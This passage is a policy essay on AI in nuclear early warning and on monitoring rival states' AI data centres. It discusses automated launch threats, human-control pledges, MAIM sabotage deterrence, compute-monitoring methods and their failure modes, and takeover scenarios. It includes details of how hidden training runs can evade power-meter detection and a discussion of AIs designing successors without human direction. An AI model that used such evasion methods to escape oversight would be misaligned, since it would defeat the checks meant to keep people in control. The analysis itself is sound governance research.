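Some of these objections apply much less to an AI that can only raise doubts. Such a program might alert officers when a reported launch coincides with a likely reflection, matches a published notice or fits the pattern of an old computer fault. Its mistakes would tend to make officers disbelieve a real attack, which is usually the less harmful error for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. A program that can classify a warning as genuine is more dangerous, because its mistakes could encourage leaders to respond to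 a false alarm with a nuclear strike that cannot be undone.

### Threatening to launch automatically

Governments may have a reason to automate besides accuracy, which is to make their nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable when a computer would carry it out. They start from Thomas Schelling's comparison with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver knows the first can no longer swerve.

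Three experiments in Britain used a scenario set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants first read a vague public warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version with an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's early-warning system detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

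The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. Under the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent when he was in control. People also put the risk of a mistaken launch more than 13 points higher when a computer was in charge.

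Part of this may have come from the wording, which stated that a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that statement out. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to cross the line.

In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read both kinds of threat. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in either case, but the automated threat made them about nine points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

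The MPs saw hardly any difference in the risk of an accident, putting it at 28 per cent with automation and 26 without. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have trusted a government to test such a system properly before using it. The history of early warning gives little reason for that trust. The public's answers seem more realistic on this point, since in the automated version one false detection would be enough to fire a nuclear weapon, with no Petrov or NORAD officer to dismiss it.

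The experiments measured what people believe about a threat in an invented crisis, so they cannot show whether machines judge warnings well. They do show why a government might be tempted to automate its nuclear threats, since the loss of control makes those threats frightening. The same loss of control would also let a false alarm start a war. Soviet planners considered similar automation for Perimeter in the 1980s but did not adopt it. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to react. Very few specialists agree with them.

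### Promises of human control

Most nuclear-armed governments that have discussed the subject say that people will stay in control, but they promise different things. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain use broader wording that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The 2022 US nuclear policy review used nearly the same words about the president's decisions.

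The French and British formula includes the word "informing". An early-warning system informs the decision to launch, so the formula arguably requires people to be involved in judging a warning. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself.

American law is closer to the narrower version. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions the functioning of weapons, the checking of orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision must require positive human actions. It does not mention the assessment of warnings.

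In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a non-binding resolution of 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. In the preamble, it expressed concern about automation bias and shorter response times, both of which matter for early warning, but its demands do not mention early warning by name.

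The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, those voting against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear weapon state supported the resolution, so China must have abstained. Britain, France and the United States opposed a text close to their own declared policies. One reason may be that they dislike outside rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats complained that a separate resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime".

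Supporters of human control tried again at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that the proposals at first had unusually broad support. Only Russia opposed the language in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews, and the language disappeared from the text. The conference ended without agreement on a final document.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to open a line of communication about AI risks. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that, after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This seems broader than the 2024 statement, since deciding whether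 a warning is real is also a military decision. But the account is Bessent's summary, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

On 4 December 2026, a UN conference of the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

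Governments also have no shared definition of human control or "human in the loop", according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Having a person in the loop does not rule out mistakes, since an officer sent Hawaii's false alert and a crew shot down the Tornado.

In all four of the best-documented nuclear false alarms, people kept control of the decision to launch, so both superpowers would have met the standard that Biden and Xi set. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had wrongly reported an attack would also meet that standard. A promise that covered warning would have to be more specific. Governments could promise to give officers the raw sensor readings on a separate display, to keep any single program from judging both satellite and radar data, and to prevent any program from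 raising an alert level by itself. Other countries could hardly verify this without inspecting some of a government's most secret equipment. But each government would be safer taking these steps even if its rivals did not.

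## Whether the record applies to automated alerts about a rival's AI computing

Some strategists expect governments to watch each other's data centres much as they watch missile fields, and to act if a rival seems close to a dangerous advance in AI. A false alarm would then be a report that a rival has a threatening AI project when the project is harmless or does not exist.

### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

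The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, because a state that had it alone might be able to overpower every other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

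The responses they expect escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. They deny advocating attacks, but Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that they argue both that states will behave this way and that governments should try to make such deterrence more likely and more stable. Supporting a threat is different from supporting an attack, but a threat deters only if the state making it might carry it out.

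Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM is preemption. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges this and compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A missile warning system is meant to detect missiles a rival has already fired, but a warning about an AI project would be partly a forecast of what the rival might achieve later.

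Governments may not act on such a forecast. For a case in which China tries to stop an American project, Delaney puts the chance that threats or attacks would delay AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. That figure multiplies three personal guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful about war, calling it hard to imagine that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. If so, a false alarm would be more likely to lead to a cyberattack than to a missile strike.

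### What compute monitoring can detect

Compute monitoring means watching chips, data centres and power use for signs of large AI training runs. Some of it is already done publicly, though intelligence agencies can presumably do more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's largest AI data centres. It looks in the images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and follows construction from land clearing to the last roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes similar work.

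Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared how small a data centre could be found by each measure in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an automatic image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, and agencies with better images may find smaller sites.

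Chip records cover more of the world's computing power but contain less information about where it is. Epoch AI had traced nearly 16 million of about 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a fuller search. New chips should be easier to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need.

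Closer monitoring would require the rival's cooperation. It could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning some of a data centre's declared work to check that the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all traffic between a group of AI computers and the outside world, but leaves open which kinds of work an agreement should allow. These measures are still proposals. No government appears to have publicly described an automated alert for a rival's training runs, though secret ones may exist.

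### Telling training from serving users

Training adjusts a model by running data through it. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer users' questions. The same building can do both, and a satellite image does not show which is happening. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

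A site's power use may reveal more. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, and the site's power use drops during each exchange. Serving users doesn't produce this steady, shared rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for the rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide from five minutes of readings, and gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods when the site was mainly serving users.

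A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent error rate would mean almost three false alarms per site per day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines evidence over a whole day, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent use. The best attempt to hide training escaped detection in 13 per cent of day-long tests. In a small experiment, training hidden this way needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

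These error rates may not hold at a real site, because they come from a model of data-centre power rather than measurements from a large facility. The meter detects only a repeating pattern of power use. Running a finished model over a large batch of documents might produce a similar pattern, as might scientific calculations unrelated to AI. The researchers also measured a slow oscillation on a real chip, caused by the chip's power-management circuit. They suggest keeping a list of known false signals for each site. Engineers at Thule did much the same when they filtered out echoes from the moon, but they controlled the radar and knew what caused the echoes. A foreign verifier would need access to the rival's equipment to make such a list.

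Even if a power meter correctly detects that a site is training a model, the model may be harmless. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a limit on the computing in one training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so a run could be a thousand times over one limit and still within another. Hendrycks and Khoja are most concerned about AI systems that design their successors without human direction, which they call an intelligence recursion. A power meter cannot show whether people or programs are directing the research. Delaney adds that an intelligence recursion may have no clear beginning, since companies can automate their research gradually.

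Monitoring can also miss a real threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with much less computing than leading American models needed. A monitor that counted only chips and megawatts could miss a project that advanced through better algorithms.

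### How the two kinds of warning compare

Officials would usually have far more time to assess an AI warning than a missile warning. An ICBM arrives in about half an hour, while data centres take months or years to build and the largest training runs last days to months. But a false missile alarm also ends quickly, because the predicted impact time passes and nothing explodes, as at Moorestown in 1962. A false suspicion about an AI project could last for years, because there is no predicted impact time and, if no breakthrough appears, the project may be harmless, slow or well hidden.

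Evidence about AI computing is also harder to interpret than evidence of a rocket launch. A rocket's flame and path show fairly clearly what it is, though not always why somebody launched it. A data centre's purpose depends much more on its owner's intentions. Blum and Paté-Cornell describe a similar difficulty with nuclear programmes: a country that wants energy may need only a reactor and a small enrichment plant, but for a country that feels threatened, the same equipment may be a step towards a bomb. Their model therefore estimates a rival's aims and industrial capacity before estimating what it will do next.

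The missile alarm most like an alert about AI computing came in 1995, when a radar crew correctly tracked a Norwegian rocket but could not identify it. Governments could announce large training runs in advance, as many do missile tests, and say where and when each run would take place and how much power it would use. A meter could then confirm that an announced run had taken place, but not that the model was safe or that there was no second, secret run.

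Having several sources of evidence also helps less than it does with missiles, where satellites and radar rarely show the same error. Satellite images, electricity records and chip purchases are separate sources, but they all mainly measure the size of a computing site. A popular chatbot service needs many chips, a lot of power and heavy cooling, so all three would match and could still mislead an analyst about the site's purpose. Arnold imagines American officials seeing a Chinese stockpile of chips as part of a race to superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud-computing service, a mistake that finding more chips would only reinforce. Evidence from inspectors, staff or the software would be more useful.

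An automated alert could hide this weakness by combining everything into one score. An official might see three confirmations of a secret project when the sources had confirmed only that the building was large. The official would need the separate readings, as SAC's officers needed the direct sensor feeds in 1979.

The base rate depends on what the alert is about. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another, but companies train large models all the time. A report that a rival is training one would usually be true and would not be alarming by itself. A report of a secret bid for world dominance is much more likely to be false, but there is no list of past cases to use in estimating how much more likely. Warning officers have also had practice dismissing thousands of odd missile signals, and officials watching AI projects would start with far less.

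Another difference is that SAC's crews could undo their first response in June 1980 by switching off their engines, while most steps on the MAIM ladder are acts against another country. Some of the damage could be undone, because engineers regularly save copies of a model during training and could restart an interrupted run from one of them. A missile strike on a data centre, however, would kill people and could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

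### An invented alert

By Bayes' rule, the probability officials should give to an alert being correct depends on how common they believed secret projects were before it. In a hypothetical example, suppose a rival has 1,000 large data centres, two of which are secretly being used to develop superintelligence. Over a year, an automated monitor flags 90 per cent of secret projects and 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average it will flag 1.8 secret projects and about 10 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a secret project is about 15 per cent.

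Suppose officials consult a second source about the sites that the monitor has flagged. A source that mainly measures size might appear to confirm 80 per cent of the secret projects and 70 per cent of the innocent sites. One that provides evidence about purpose, such as an inspection, might confirm 80 per cent of the secret projects but only 10 per cent of the innocent sites. The table also shows the results if 20 of the 1,000 sites were secret projects.

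| Evidence | Chance of a secret project if there are 2 in 1,000 | Chance of a secret project if there are 20 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 15% | 65% |
| Monitor and a second source about size | 17% | 68% |
| Monitor and a second source about purpose | 59% | 94% |

The second source about size adds very little, though on a screen it would look like confirmation. The assumed number of secret projects matters much more, and nobody knows the true number. If it were zero, every alert would be false. A government made more suspicious by something unrelated, such as a dispute over Taiwan, might move from the first column to the second without any change in the evidence.

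Missile submarines make it fairly safe to wait out a doubtful missile warning, but MAIM assumes a country could have no such protection against a rival with superintelligence. Suppose officials therefore think failing to stop a real project would be ten times worse than attacking an innocent data centre. By the rule for acting on a warning, p > C ÷ (C + L), an attack would be worthwhile if the chance of a real project exceeded 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. An alert from the monitor alone would meet this threshold, even though 85 per cent of such alerts would be false.

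That rule compares attacking now with never attacking. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model includes a third choice, to wait for more information, and its value depends on how quickly the threat is developing. Suppose another month of checking would expose 80 per cent of false alarms and never clear a real project by mistake. If the alert has an 85 per cent chance of being false and attacking an innocent site would cause harm C, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.85 × 0.8 × C, or 0.68C.

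Waiting also gives a real project time to succeed. If a real project had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding during that month, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.15 × 0.02 × 10C, or 0.03C, so waiting would be much better. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.75C, and attacking at once would look slightly better. The evidence about the data centre is the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because of a belief about how fast AI can advance.

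### Whether there would be time to check

The two sides disagree about how long an intelligence recursion could take. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis identifies a key assumption of the proposal, that rivals can see a dangerous level of progress coming and stop it in time. He argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if a recursion did prove too fast, governments could agree on an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

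An earlier limit would leave more time to respond but would probably cause more false alarms, because more harmless projects would cross it. Designers of missile sensors face the same choice when they set a detection threshold.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Arnold describes how fear could increase this danger. If each government suspects the other is about to attack its AI projects, each has a reason to attack first, even if neither is close to a breakthrough.

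Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. In their view, a known series of escalating responses, regular talks and agreed inspections would make an unjustified attack less likely. A government could begin with mild measures to show its concern, giving the other side a chance to explain or stop.

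Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government could misread a rival's data centre without any theory of deterrence. But officials who have a prepared plan to sabotage data centres will find it easier to act on a mistake, much as the option to launch under attack gives a president something to order within minutes. Mild sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. They argue that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. That may be true, but sabotage that the victim takes for an equipment failure conveys no warning. If the site was harmless, the victim would also not know which activity to stop.

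Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a detection. That is reasonable in a technical survey, but the same gap would be dangerous in a working system. Governments could decide in advance what evidence each response would require, as SAC did for its bomber crews after June 1980. For instance, they might decide that an alert from one monitor is enough to question the rival and request an inspection, but never enough to justify sabotage.

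More time also helps only if officials use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis, when policymakers would face huge streams of AI-generated data and pressure to decide quickly. Some of that pressure would come from their own belief that the rival was about to win.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003

The American judgement on Iraqi weapons shows that people can have months to check a warning and still be wrong. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the nuclear case concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for uranium enrichment centrifuges, while Energy Department specialists thought artillery rockets were more likely. The specialists were right,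 but their doubts did not change the main conclusion.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and a presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

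Like AI chips, the aluminum tubes had more than one use, and analysts who already suspected Iraq assumed the threatening one. They also expected Iraq to hide its weapons, so finding nothing barely reassured them. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, so reports that seemed to support each other often had the same source. More time would not have corrected these errors unless someone had been willing to treat an empty site as evidence that Iraq had no such weapons.

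Some historians think American leaders wanted war for other reasons and would have invaded even with better evidence, so poor intelligence may have had little effect on the decision. A government that wanted to slow down a rival's AI industry could likewise use an ambiguous alert as a pretext.

### Making it safer to wait

Some researchers would rather reduce the harm from failing to detect a rival's project than threaten to attack the project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and proposes making the AI sector more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

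In the invented example, resilience would reduce the harm from failing to stop a real project. If that harm were only as great as the harm from attacking an innocent site, officials would need to be more than 50 per cent sure before attacking, and the monitor's alert would leave them far less sure than that.

It is unclear whether any amount of resilience could protect a country against a rival with superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that such a rival could dominate everyone else. Delaney describes a reason to doubt this, which is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before its opponent noticed, and dozens of warheads might survive. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to attack a data centre on weak evidence.
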